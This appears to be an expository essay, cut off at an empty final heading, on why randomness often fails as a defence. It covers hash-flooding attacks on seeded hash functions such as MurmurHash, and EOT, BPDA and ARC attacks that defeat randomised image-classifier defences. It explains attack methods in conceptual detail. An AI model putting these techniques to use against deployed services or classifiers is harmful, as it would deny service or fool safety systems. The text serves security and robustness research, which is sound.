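Most languages had no protection against hash flooding when Alexander Klink and Julian Wälde demonstrated it against common web software in December 2011. *SipHash* (Aumasson and Bernstein, 2012) cites Klink and Wälde's result that 500 KB of chosen form data kept a PHP server busy for a minute. oCERT (2011), a group that coordinated security reports for open-source software, listed Java, PHP, Python, Ruby and the JavaScript engine V8 among the affected systems.

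Many projects responded by mixing a random seed into their existing hash functions. The program draws the seed when it starts and keeps it until it stops. Python added such a seed but left it off by default. oCERT listed Ruby 1.9 as safe because its hash function already had a random seed.

Eleven months later, oCERT (2012) reported that attackers could predict collisions in Ruby 1.9 even though the seed was random and secret. The fault was in the hash function, MurmurHash, which several other systems also used.

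### Keys that collide under every seed

A secret seed can fail to protect a hash table if keys that collide under one seed collide under every other. Suppose a table has 1,000 slots and the hash of a number is the number itself, so that its last three digits give the slot. The keys 1,234, 2,234 and 3,234 all land in slot 234. If the table adds a secret seed of 77 to every key before finding its slot, all three land in slot 311, and any other seed also puts them in a single slot. Multiplying each key by a second secret number doesn't separate them either, because the differences between them remain multiples of 1,000. An attacker can therefore make the keys collide without knowing which slot they will share.

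MurmurHash has a subtler form of this weakness, which Aumasson, Bernstein and Boßlet exploited in *Hash-flooding DoS reloaded* (2012). In outline, the function works as follows.

1. Start a running value from the seed.
2. Take the next block of the key and scramble it by fixed, public steps that don't involve the seed.
3. Combine the scrambled block with the running value, and scramble the result.
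4. Repeat until the key ends.

The second step doesn't use the seed, so an attacker can work out which change to a block will cause a given change in the running value. Aumasson and colleagues found a change whose form after the third step is predictable, whatever the running value was. A matching change to the next block then cancels it, so the altered key and the original have the same hash under every seed.

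One such pair of blocks gives two colliding keys. A key made of j pairs gives 2ʲ colliding keys, since the attacker can use either version of each pair, so 17 pairs give 131,072. Aumasson and colleagues call the result a "universal" multicollision and found similar weaknesses in Google's CityHash64.

These keys form an input x for which T(x, r) is about n²/2 at every seed r, so the average over seeds is also about n²/2, and maxₓ Eᵣ[T(x, r)] is at least about n²/2. Drawing the seed from a better random source, or drawing it more often, does not lower that average. A random draw protects only against inputs that are bad for some draws and harmless for most others. Random pivots ensure that all bad inputs are of this kind because of a symmetry in the problem, and universal hashing ensures it by design, but the developers who added seeds to MurmurHash had only assumed it. A randomised classifier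 has the same weakness if an adversarial example that works against one random draw also works against nearly all the rest.

Limits on input didn't reliably stop the attack either. The web framework Ruby on Rails capped the total size of the keys in a submitted form, but Aumasson and colleagues got around the cap by sending their keys as JSON, which the server also read into a hash table.

The mistake recurred in V8, the engine inside Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. *Node.js security updates for all active release lines, July 2025* (Solar Designer, 2025) reproduces a warning from the Node.js developers that V8 had changed its hash function and attackers could again produce collisions without knowing the seed. Cheung (2026), in *Developing a minimally HashDoS resistant, yet quickly reversible integer hash for V8*, traces the fault to constants in the new function that a configuration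 gap had left the same in every copy. The fix was to generate those constants at random too.

V8's team did not classify the flaw as a vulnerability. V8 also runs in web browsers, where a user can close a page that hangs. On a server, one malicious request can delay everyone else's.

### Inferring the secret from the answers

Universal hashing rules out keys that collide under every seed, but its guarantee covers only keys that the attacker fixes before the seed is drawn. A server uses the same secret seed for many requests, and an attacker can measure how long the responses take.

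Aumasson and Bernstein describe what follows for the function that Crosby and Wallach had recommended. It splits a key m into parts m₀, m₁, … and computes

H(m) = m₀k₀ + m₁k₁ + …,

where k₀, k₁, … are secret. Suppose the table holds a single key m, which the attacker knows. Looking up another key m′ takes slightly longer if it belongs in the same slot, because the program then has to compare the two. The attacker tries different keys, repeating each request to average out the noise, and after about ℓ guesses finds an m′ that collides with m.

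The function is linear, so H(m′ − m) is a multiple of ℓ. Adding m′ − m to m any number of times therefore gives more keys for the same slot without further guessing. With a moderate number of further guesses, the attacker collects enough equations to solve for the secret, up to multiples of ℓ, and can then compute as many collisions as desired.

This is the responsive attacker who also defeats random pivots by answering quickselect's comparisons during the run. The universality proof is still correct but doesn't apply here, because the later keys depend on effects of the random draw.

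A seed can leak through the order of a table's entries as well as through timing. Many languages let a program list entries in the order of their hash values, and websites often pass that order on to visitors. Aumasson and Bernstein recovered the whole 128-bit secret in Python's seeded hash function from two outputs. In *HashWick V8 Vulnerability*, Indutny describes guessing V8's seed from response times. The first version of the attack needed access to the same machine as the server. He called the results of a second attempt "murky", but they were enough for him to consider every V8 release line vulnerable.

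A programming error can also expose a seed. Node.js (2017) announced that all copies of a given release had been using the same seed. The program drew a random seed but then overwrote it at startup with one from a saved snapshot. An attacker could presumably have read the seed from a downloaded copy, so these servers were little better protected than ones with no seed.

Quickselect can draw new pivots for every run, but a hash table that changed its secret would have to move every stored item to a new slot. The secret therefore has to stay hidden through many observations, so the hash function's outputs must not reveal it.

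### SipHash

Aumasson and Bernstein designed SipHash for this purpose. It takes a secret 128-bit key (separate from the keys stored in the table) and is meant to be a pseudorandom function. An attacker without the secret key should be unable to distinguish its outputs from those of a function chosen at random, even after seeing the outputs for many inputs of the attacker's choice. Aumasson and Bernstein assume the worst leak, in which the attacker learns the slot of every string submitted, so that developers don't have to work out how much their programs reveal.

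SipHash keeps a running state of four 64-bit numbers, all of which depend on the secret from the start. It mixes each eight-byte block of input into this state with two rounds of additions, rotations and XORs (bitwise comparisons of two numbers), and finishes with four more rounds. How a change in the input spreads depends on the carries in the additions, which depend in turn on a state that the attacker doesn't know. The attacker's change cancels with certainty in MurmurHash, but the most likely path that Aumasson and Bernstein found for a change through four rounds of SipHash had an estimated probability of 2⁻¹³⁴, even for an attacker who could see part of the hidden state.

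Confidence in SipHash rests on failed attacks and the judgement of cryptographers, not on a proof. It is designed to withstand an attacker who adapts to the system's responses, whereas the theorem for universal hashing covers only an oblivious attacker, who chooses inputs without seeing those responses. SipHash is also fairly fast. On one processor, it took 141 cycles to hash 16 bytes, compared with 82 for CityHash and 600 for MD5, an older cryptographic hash function.

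Ruby (2012) replaced MurmurHash with SipHash in its November security update. Its developers still advised limiting the size of untrusted input to programs, and were not sure that a language could protect against such attacks in future.

Even a perfect pseudorandom function leaves some room for attack. In a table with ℓ slots, an attacker who can see collisions will find the first after about √ℓ guesses, and can then find more keys for the same slot at about ℓ guesses each. If the table has about n slots, collecting n colliding keys takes about n² guesses. To collect 100,000, the attacker would have to send about 10 billion strings, more than the 5 billion comparisons that inserting the colliding keys would cause. With a weak hash function, the attacker needs to send only the 100,000 colliding strings. Giving each table its own secret also forces the attacker to start again for every table.

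These defences fail once an attacker learns the secret seed. perl11's *The dangerous SipHash myth* points out that the attacker can then hash strings privately and keep those that share a slot. It reports finding 16,000 such keys in under a second. This works against any hash function, because a table has few slots compared with the number of possible keys. The article goes too far in calling SipHash "security theatre" on these grounds, since SipHash is designed to keep its outputs from revealing the seed.

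Other protections need no secret. A balanced search tree keeps its keys in sorted order and finds any of them in a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the number of keys. Inserting 100,000 keys takes roughly 17 comparisons per key, or under two million in all, whatever the attacker sends. Heimes (2012), a Python developer, considered a tree the best answer to hash flooding and a hash function with cryptographic properties the second best. Most languages have kept hash tables because they are faster in ordinary use.

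Node.js chose a weaker protection in March 2026 for strings that look like whole numbers. V8 had been hashing these without a seed, and Cheung reports that about 2 MB of chosen numbers could hang a fast laptop for half a minute. SipHash was unsuitable because V8 needs to recover each number quickly from its hash. The new function scrambles the number in three reversible rounds with secret multipliers. Cheung doesn't present it as cryptographically secure. Its safety depends on attackers never seeing a hash value and finding timing over a network too noisy to be worth the effort. Those assumptions are reasonable for a value that stays inside the server, but many classifiers return their output to the person who submitted the input.

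## Random resizing and other random changes to images

An image classifier can draw new random values for every image, as quickselect does for every run, so it has no long-lived secret to leak. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) proposed a defence of this kind that changes the image but not the network. It takes a 299 × 299 pixel image and does the following.

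1. Resize the image to r × r pixels, where r is a random whole number from 299 to 330.
2. Put the result at a random position in a frame of 331 × 331 pixels and fill the rest of the frame with zeros.
3. Let the network label the padded image.

An image of size r fits into the frame in (331 − r + 1)² positions, which is 33² for the smallest size and 2² for the largest. The total over all sizes is 12,528 patterns. The changes reduce ordinary accuracy only slightly. Xie and colleagues used photographs from ImageNet, a large collection in 1,000 classes, and chose 5,000 that all their networks labelled correctly. With the random changes, the network Inception-v3 still labelled 97.3% of them correctly.

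### Three tests and an "impossible" attack

Xie and colleagues reasoned that an attack in many small steps fits its changes closely to one network and one arrangement of pixels, so slightly resizing or moving the image should spoil them. They tested this with three attackers. The first doesn't know that the image will be randomly resized and moved, and attacks the original network. The second knows this and attacks the network with one fixed pattern, in which the image is centred in the frame. The third attacks the network with 21 fixed patterns at once, made from five sizes with up to five positions each.

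The table shows the accuracy of the defended Inception-v3 against each attack. The single-step attack changes every pixel once, by the full budget of 10 of the 256 brightness levels. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner take many steps to search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

| Patterns the attacker prepares for | Single step | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 52.4% | 98.3% | 96.9% |
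| One | 51.8% | 98.2% | 97.4% |
| 21 | 32.8% | 81.3% | 62.9% |

The lowest figure for this network is 32.8%. Another network, ResNet-v2-101, fell to 21.7% under the same attack, while a third, trained on adversarial examples (adversarial training), stayed above 86% throughout. The defence came second among 107 entries in a 2017 competition when used with that third network.

Preparing an attack for 21 patterns instead of one did a lot of damage, which suggests that preparing for more patterns would do more. Xie and colleagues acknowledged that the strongest attacker would consider all 12,528 patterns, but called this "computationally impossible" and said the search "may not even converge".

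### Expectation over transformation

An attacker doesn't need to go through all the patterns. To estimate the average height of a population, we measure a random sample, and an attacker can estimate the average effect of a change to an image in the same way. This attack is called expectation over transformation, or EOT. It looks for the change δ within the budget that makes the average loss as large as possible:

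max over δ of Eₜ[ L(f(t(x + δ)), y) ].

Here t is a random transformation, f the network, L the loss and y the true label. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so m random draws give an estimate of it:

∇Eₜ[ L(f(t(x + δ)), y) ] ≈ (1/m) · Σⱼ ∇L(f(tⱼ(x + δ)), y).

The attack is projected gradient descent with this estimate in place of the ordinary gradient. Each step now goes as follows.

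1. Draw m new random transformations, and apply each to a copy of the current image.
2. For each copy, compute how the loss would change with each pixel of the image before the transformation.
3. Average these m gradients, and move every pixel a little in the direction of the average, staying within the budget.

Suppose four draws give gradients of +0.5, −0.1, +0.3 and +0.1 for one pixel. The average is +0.2, so the attack brightens the pixel, although this makes the image slightly less effective under the second draw. Over many steps, changes that help under most patterns build up, while those that help under only a few cancel out.

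Athalye and colleagues used EOT to attack the defence of Xie and colleagues and reduced the accuracy of Inception-v3 from 32.8% to 0.0%. Their budget was about 8 brightness levels, smaller than the 10 in the earlier test. They attribute the earlier result to the 21-pattern attack overfitting to its fixed patterns. Their task was also harder because each image had to receive a particular, randomly chosen wrong label, and an attack counted only if the network misclassified the image in all ten runs. If the network misclassified each image with probability 0.9 per run, only about 35% of the images would be misclassified in all ten. An accuracy of 0.0% therefore means that almost every attacked image fooled the network under almost every draw.

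The attacker in this test is oblivious, because it finishes the adversarial example before the defence draws the size and position that decide the label. Random pivots protect quickselect against such an attacker. The random changes to the image fail because a single perturbation δ can cause a wrong label under almost every draw r, so max over δ of Pᵣ[ f(x + δ, r) ≠ y ] is close to 1. Similarly, some sets of keys collide under every seed of MurmurHash. An attacker can derive those keys from the structure of the hash function, but has to search for the perturbation and can confirm that it works only through repeated trials.

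Such images are unsurprising, because all 12,528 patterns give the same network nearly the same picture, moved or enlarged by a few pixels. A good network recognises an object in any of these positions, so a change that misleads it in one position is likely to mislead it in others.

Athalye and colleagues broke other random defences in the same way. One randomly switched off parts of the network while it ran, and averaging over ten draws per step reduced its accuracy to 0%. Another dropped random pixels and filled them in again, or rebuilt the picture from patches of clean images. Its designers had called the attacker's lack of access to the random draw "particularly crucial in developing strong defenses". These image operations have no usable gradient, so Athalye and colleagues ran them normally when computing the label but treated them as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient.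 Accuracy again fell to 0%. Substituting a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient is called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA.

Some recent papers still defend random changes on the grounds that averaging over them takes more computation. *MOAT* (2026) uses random resizing against images built to make a vision model run slowly, an attack much closer to the median-of-3 killer than mislabelling is, and argues that EOT would need significantly more computation to produce such images. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) randomly alters the parts of an image where it suspects a hostile patch, and relies on the random selection to defeat EOT. Eight years earlier, Athalye and colleagues had rejected this measure of security, arguing that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. That is slightly too strong when the attacker needs a new image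 every few milliseconds, but right when the attacker can prepare a single image in advance. The guarantee for random pivots holds however much computing power the attacker has.

### Attacks without averaging

The EOT attack on the defence of Xie and colleagues averaged over 30 draws in each of 1,000 steps, or 30,000 gradient computations per image. To test whether the averaging was necessary, Gao and colleagues repeated published EOT attacks on five randomised defences with a single draw per step, changing only settings such as the number and size of the steps. The attacks succeeded at rates between 96.1% and 100%. Against the defence of Xie and colleagues, the attack reached 100% with 200 gradient computations per image.

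The single-draw attack works because it also averages over draws, but more slowly. Each step uses a new draw. If the steps are small, the image hardly changes between them, so the total change is the sum of many small moves, each made under a different draw. Gao and colleagues demonstrated this on a defence that rotates the image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way. With 50 gradient computations per image, ten steps of five draws and fifty steps of one draw both succeeded on all 1,000 images.

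Explicit averaging helps the attacker when the random changes are large. Against strong random noise, an attack that averaged ten draws at each of 100 steps succeeded on 40.3% of images, while one that used a single draw at each of 1,000 steps succeeded on 34.8%. Both used 1,000 draws in total. An obvious defense is therefore to add much more randomness.

### Twenty-five transformations

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), introduced in 2019, as a response to EOT. Because attackers can average over a moderate number of transformations, BaRT confronts them with an enormous number. It has 25 transformations. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) lists types including JPEG compression, swirling, zooming, added noise and colour changes, and explains that BaRT picks the transformations, their order and their settings at random. There are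 about 6.4 million ordered sequences of five different transformations, even without counting the settings.

BaRT's designers tested it with EOT and reported accuracy under attack 24 times as high as that of earlier defences. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, traced much of this accuracy to poor gradients in the attack. The designers had estimated the gradients with BPDA, using small neural networks trained to imitate the transformations. Each output pixel of these networks depends only on input pixels up to 11 places away, so the networks can't imitate cropping, which may move a pixel much further in an image 224 pixels wide.

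Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and varied only how the attack computed its gradients. The attack could change each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels.

| Gradients used by the attack | BaRT's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% |
| Imitation networks, as in the original test | 52.3% |
| Transformations treated as leaving the image unchanged | 36.5% |
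| Exact gradients where they exist, imitation networks elsewhere | 25.2% |

Pretending that the transformations did nothing worked better than imitating them badly. None of this required the attacker to learn anything about the draw.

They then built the best defence of this type they could, using only transformations with exact gradients and tuning their settings automatically. Ordinary EOT left it with 70.8% accuracy on Imagenette, and an improved attack left it with 6.3%. Gradients from different draws disagree so much that an average over a few of them is mostly noise, and all the improvements address this problem. The new attack averages the network's scores before computing the loss, gives more weight to gradients that transfer well between networks, and uses momentum so that earlier draws still influence each step. Accuracy kept falling for more than a thousand steps.

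An adversarially trained network with no randomness kept 37.1% accuracy in the same setting. The random defence did better on CIFAR-10, at 29.9%, but still worse than the adversarially trained network, at 45.3%. The large number of possible transformations made the defence harder to test but did not make it as strong as the deterministic one.

### Robustness and invariance

Gao and colleagues offer a more general reason to expect such failures. They call a classifier invariant to a defence's randomness if every draw gives the label that the classifier would give without the defence:

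F(t(x)) = F(x) for every transformation t and every input x.

A defence can't protect a classifier that is invariant in this sense, because any adversarial change that fools the undefended classifier also fools it under every random draw. But designers want near-invariance, because without it the random changes cause errors on ordinary images. When the changes are large, designers retrain the network on transformed images until it classifies them accurately. Gao and colleagues did this with up to six of BaRT's transformations on Imagenette. Retraining raised accuracy on ordinary images above 90%, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. Xie and colleagues' defence needed no retraining, presumably because Inception-v3 was already almost invariant to small shifts.

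Gao and colleagues make the argument exact with an example in which each input is a single number. Half of the inputs belong to class +1 and follow a normal distribution with mean 1. The other half belong to class −1 and follow a normal distribution with mean −1. Both distributions have standard deviation 1. The classifier returns the sign of the number, and the attacker may move the number by up to ε, which we set to 0.5. We write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

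Without a defence, the classifier is right with probability Φ(1) = 84.1% before the attack. The attacker moves every input 0.5 towards the other class, which lowers this to Φ(0.5) = 69.1%. So 69.1/84.1, or 82.2%, of the correct answers stay correct.

The defence adds random noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 to each input, so the classes now have means 2 and 0, each with standard deviation √2. The classifier's accuracy is ½[Φ(2/√2) + Φ(0)] = 71.1% without an attack and ½[Φ(1.5/√2) + Φ(−0.5/√2)] = 60.9% under attack. It therefore keeps 85.7% of its accuracy under attack.

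Retraining on the noisy inputs moves the threshold from 0 to 1, the best value for those inputs. Accuracy is then Φ(1/√2) = 76.0% without an attack and Φ(0.5/√2) = 63.8% with one, so the classifier keeps 83.9% of its accuracy when attacked.

With a majority vote, the defence draws the noise many times for each input and takes the most common answer. The noise then cancels out, so the classifier again returns the sign of the original number.

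| Stage | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Defence added | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| After retraining | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| After majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Adding the defence lowers accuracy under attack from 69.1% to 60.9%, as the middle column shows. Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, the share of correct answers that survive the attack. That share rises only because the noise already makes 13 of every 100 answers wrong before any attack. Many of those inputs lie close to the threshold, where the attack would have succeeded anyway, and they no longer count as its successes. This apparent benefit shrinks as retraining and voting restore ordinary accuracy, a trade-off that Gao and colleagues prove is strict in their setting.

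No classifier can beat 69.1% here, with or without randomness. An attacker who moves every input by 0.5 leaves two normal distributions with means 0.5 and −0.5, and the sign of the number is the best possible guide to which one an input came from. A random rule is a mixture of fixed rules, so it can't do better than the best of them. This limits what we can conclude from the example, because its undefended classifier is already as good as possible, whereas an ordinary image network scores about 0% under attack and has plenty of room to improve.

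Gao and colleagues also point to a possible way out of the trade-off. A classifier might give steady answers on ordinary images while its answers on attacked images still vary from one random draw to the next. Several newer defences aim for this.

### Defences of 2025 and 2026

*DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) puts four small filters in front of an unchanged network and uses them at random. It trains the filters so that the network gives the same label through each of them, but the gradients through different filters point in different directions. A change that raises the loss through one filter should then have little effect through the others. On four ImageNet networks, with an attack budget of 4 brightness levels, accuracy under gradient attacks with EOT was between 48% and 57%. It was only 3% to 10% for filters trained without separating the gradients, and 5% to 11% for BaRT in the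 same test.

Their theorem covers changes made against a single filter, but an EOT attacker optimizes against all four at once. The attack also ran for only 40 steps. With only four filters, an attacker could compute the exact average over them at every step, and a long attack that did this would be a much better test.

Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *DIGN*, start from an adversarially trained network, add random noise to the image and train small extra components to handle the noise. They then smooth the noisy image with a filter that preserves edges. Under attack with the usual limit of 8 brightness levels, their accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 76.1%, compared with 47.0% for the original network. An earlier defence, from *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026), reached 59.4% when Ye and colleagues reproduced it. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither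 Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report 76.6% for a network of coupled oscillating units that start in random states.

These CIFAR-10 figures come from the random mode of AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks, with 20 draws per step. Sitawarin and colleagues had tried the same mode and number of draws on their tuned defence, and measured an accuracy of 84% to 89%, compared with 6.3% under their own attack. One reason they give is that AutoAttack usually stops working on an image after the first wrong label, which may come from a single lucky draw, instead of continuing until most draws give a wrong label. A result from this mode can therefore be far too high, and it can't establish that a defence is robust. Re-testing the final images can also change the measured accuracy. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) re-tested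 saved adversarial examples against a purification defence, which uses a generative model to clean images, and found substantially higher accuracy than during the attack.

Randomness probably doesn't explain the oscillating network's accuracy under attack. Habibi and colleagues also trained a version with fixed starting states, and it scored 76.8%. Adversarial examples made for an ordinary network and transferred to theirs lowered its accuracy to 70.6%, further than AutoAttack did with full knowledge of their network. They conclude that stronger attacks may lower it further. According to Athalye and colleagues, one sign that a defence is hiding its gradients is that an attack with less knowledge of the network does better.

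In DIGN without the smoothing filter, the network scores 70.0% with noise and 37.4% when Ye and colleagues switch the noise off. Either the noise prevents any single change from working on most draws, or such changes exist and the noise keeps the attack from finding them.

Their measurements give some idea of how well it could hide them. Gradients of the unfiltered network under pairs of independent draws were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of about 0.001 (1 would mean the same direction), compared with 0.43 for a network with noise but no extra components. If the gradients are about equally long, the part they share has about a thousandth of the squared length of a single gradient. Averaging K draws divides the squared error by K, so 20 draws leave an error of about a twentieth of that squared length, some 50 times as large as the shared part the attacker is looking for.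 Making the two equal would take roughly 1,000 draws per step. The attack can make up for some of this over many steps, as the single-draw attacks of Gao and colleagues do, but 20 draws are very few for such a network.

A small shared gradient can also indicate real protection, because small changes then have little effect on the average loss. But without the filter, accuracy kept falling as the attack used more draws, from 74.9% with 5 to 70.3% with 20 and 68.7% with 30, so the attack had not reached its limit. With the filter, accuracy fell only from 80.5% with 5 draws to 79.7% with 30. These attacks took 20 steps, while the attack that broke the tuned defence of Sitawarin and colleagues needed more than a thousand.

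Ye and colleagues also tried two attacks that avoid the noisy gradients. One made adversarial examples with the noise off and tested them with it on, which left accuracy at 75.8%. The other used no gradients and adjusted the image according to the network's scores, averaged over 20 runs for each of up to 5,000 queries, which left accuracy at 75.7%. These results make it unlikely that DIGN can be broken trivially. A long attack with hundreds of draws per step and the improvements of Sitawarin and colleagues would be more informative. Until someone runs one, 76.1% is best read as an upper limit on DIGN's accuracy under attack.

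In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues report finding no evidence that random changes to the input work against attackers with full knowledge of the system. They suggest using randomness differently, by dividing a task into parts that have little in common, such as the frequency bands of a speech recording, and choosing among them at random. An attacker would then need a single change that works on every part, and such a change may not exist.

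## Choosing at random among several classifiers

Randomly resized or shifted versions of an image all go to the same network, so one change to the image often fools the network on nearly all of them. A defence might do better to keep several different networks and pick one at random for each input. An attacker would then need a change that fools many networks at once, and such a change may not exist.

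Suppose two classifiers both label an image correctly. One change within the perturbation budget fools the first, another fools the second, and no change fools both. If the defender always uses the same classifier, an attacker who knows which one it is can fool it every time, but if the defender tosses a coin for each input, either change works only half the time. With ten such classifiers, each change works a tenth of the time. Random pivots protect quickselect in the same way, because the attacker can't predict the choice.

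### A game with no stable outcome

*Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) treats attack and defence as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The defender picks a classifier, and the attacker picks a change for every possible input. The attacker's score is the risk, which is the expected share of inputs that get a wrong label. A pair of choices is an equilibrium if each is the best reply to the other.

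Pinot and colleagues prove that the game has no equilibrium when neither side uses randomness, provided that the attacker incurs a small penalty for altering inputs. For example, a classifier might return the sign of a number, and the attacker might be able to move each number by up to 0.5. Because of the penalty, the attacker moves only numbers that this will push across zero into the wrong class. Numbers of class +1 between 0 and 0.5 therefore move below zero, and any numbers now between 0 and 0.5 belong to class −1. The defender would do better to label that strip −1, but this creates new boundaries for the attacker to exploit. The researchers conclude that adversarial training can never give a perfect defence, because a different attack will work best on the retrained network.

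The proof depends on the attacker's penalty for altering inputs. An attacker who can alter them without penalty loses nothing by moving every number 0.5 towards the other class. If the two classes are mirror images, as in the earlier example with two normal distributions, the sign is still the best classifier and the game has an equilibrium.

Their second theorem supports using mixtures, meaning random choices among fixed classifiers. For any classifier h₁, let h₂ be the best reply to the strongest attack on h₁. A suitable mixture of the two then has a lower risk than h₁ alone, after subtracting the attacker's costs. In a small example with points in the plane, the attacker can flip 8 points against the original classifier and 7 after adversarial training. Under an even mixture, 2 of the original 8 attacks always succeed, the other 6 succeed half the time, and 3 new attacks also succeed half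 the time, so the expected number of successes is 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5.

Pinot and colleagues trained one network adversarially, made adversarial examples against it, and trained a second network on those examples in the ordinary way. Their defence used the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. On CIFAR-10 images, when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness levels, the usual limit, the defence's accuracy was 0.55, compared with 0.42 for adversarial training alone. Accuracy on untouched images fell from 0.83 to 0.80.

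### Attacking the networks one at a time

The attack in that test followed the gradient of the average loss, as expectation over transformation does. The attacker could compute the average exactly because there were only two networks, with known probabilities. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that this was still a poor attack on mixtures.

An attack that follows the gradient of the average loss can fail even against two simple classifiers. Suppose an input has two coordinates, both 0, and the attacker may move it a distance of up to 1. One classifier errs if the first coordinate exceeds 0.9, and the other errs if the second does. Raising either coordinate to 1 fools one of them. But the gradient of the average loss points diagonally, so the attack ends near (0.71, 0.71), where both classifiers are still right. The average loss can even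 be higher there than at a point that fools one classifier, because both classifiers are close to erring.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, called ARC, deals with the classifiers one at a time.

1. Start with the classifier that the defence uses most often, and find the shortest way to change its answer.
2. Add enough of this change to the current one to fool that classifier, and scale the total to fit the budget.
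3. Keep the result unless it raises the expected accuracy of the mixture.
4. Repeat this for the next classifier. With neural networks, go through all of them many times in small steps.

For binary linear classifiers that all label the input correctly, ARC provably finds a change that fools at least one of them whenever such a change exists. Following the gradient of the average loss does not guarantee this. The table shows accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for mixtures trained by the method of Pinot and colleagues.

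| Network type | One adversarially trained network | Mixture, average-loss attack | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.23% | 59.27% | 44.59% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |

Against ARC, every mixture does worse than the single network. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probabilities, the best choice was always to use only the adversarially trained network, which removes the randomness. They also restarted the average-loss attack from ten random points and kept the result with the highest loss. This should have strengthened the attack, but the ResNet-20 mixture's accuracy rose from 61.10% to 62.95%, a sign that the attack was maximising the wrong quantity.

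A simple calculation would also have shown that the reported 55% accuracy under attack is too high. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) reports that the second network in such a mixture has no robustness. In the test by Pinot and colleagues, the first network is chosen with probability 0.8 and fails on 58% of inputs under attack. An attacker can target the first network on those inputs and the second on the other 42%. The mixture then errs with probability at least 0.58 · 0.8 + 0.42 · 0.2 = 0.548, so its accuracy under attack can't be above about 45%.

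### Training networks for a mixture

The 2023 paper works out exactly when a mixture of two classifiers helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be their risks, and let p be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier but not both with the same change. A mixture beats both classifiers if and only if

p > |η₁ − η₂|.

The best mixture then chooses each network with equal probability and has a risk of (η₁ + η₂ − p)/2. If each network has a risk of 50% and p = 10%, the mixture's risk is 45%. The members should therefore be about equally robust, but the two networks of Pinot and colleagues are not.

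Dbouk and Shanbhag designed a training method, BARRE, on this basis. It trains the first network adversarially. Each later network starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on adversarial examples made against the whole mixture, including the new network. The method also periodically recomputes the best probabilities. Five ResNet-20 networks trained with BARRE reached 47.35% accuracy under ARC on CIFAR-10, compared with 41.99% for one network. Five networks trained adversarially from different random starting points, without BARRE, reached 45.77%, about 70% of that gain.

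Mixing five classifiers, each with a risk of at least 58%, lowered the risk to 52.65%. This improvement is far smaller than mixing could achieve in principle, since the lower bound on the risk of such a mixture is 58/5, or 11.6%. Dbouk and Shanbhag explain that p is hard to make large because adversarial examples transfer between networks.

Another test compared BARRE with a deterministic ensemble, which runs all its networks on every input and adds up their scores. With four ResNet-18 networks, the deterministic ensemble reached 52.15% and the random mixture 52.13%. In this test, random choice didn't improve accuracy, but it cut the computation per input to a quarter, since the mixture runs only one network at a time.

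### Yao's minimax principle

Andrew Yao's minimax principle, from 1977, describes the most that any random choice can achieve. Suppose there are finitely many fixed algorithms A and inputs x, and let T(A, x) be the cost of running A on x. Then

min over mixtures of maxₓ E[T(A, x)] = max over input distributions of min_A E[T(A, x)].

The two sides are equal. On the left, the defender announces a mixture of algorithms, and the attacker replies with the worst input for it. On the right, the attacker announces a distribution of inputs, and the defender replies with the best fixed algorithm for it.

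The left side is at least as large as the right. Suppose every fixed algorithm has an average cost of at least c over some distribution of inputs. A mixture's average cost over that distribution is an average of its members' costs, so it is also at least c, and the mixture's cost must be c or more on at least one input. Von Neumann's minimax theorem for zero-sum games implies the other direction, that some mixture does as well as the right side allows.

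For quickselect, the attacker's best distribution is a random order of the items, because the defender can undo any other pattern by shuffling the list first. A fixed pivot rule takes linear time on average on randomly ordered lists. Both sides of the equation are therefore linear, so some random rule must take linear time on average on every list, and choosing pivots at random is one such rule.

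For a given image, the inputs are all the altered versions within the budget, the algorithms are the classifiers available to the defender, and the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. If some distribution of altered images fools every available classifier at least 80% of the time, then any mixture of those classifiers errs with probability at least 80% on at least one altered image. Suppose the defender has three classifiers and the attacker has three possible changes, each of which fools a different pair of classifiers. A change picked uniformly at random fools each classifier two thirds of the time, so no mixture can have a worst-case error below two thirds. If a single change fools all three classifiers, every mixture always errs on that change.

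The defender can escape this limit only by adding a classifier that is right where the others are wrong. In the game Pinot and colleagues study, an attack designed to work on any classifier always does worse than one tailored to the classifier in use. This is encouraging for a defender who chooses at random, but it doesn't show how much worse the general attack does.

### The matching penny gap

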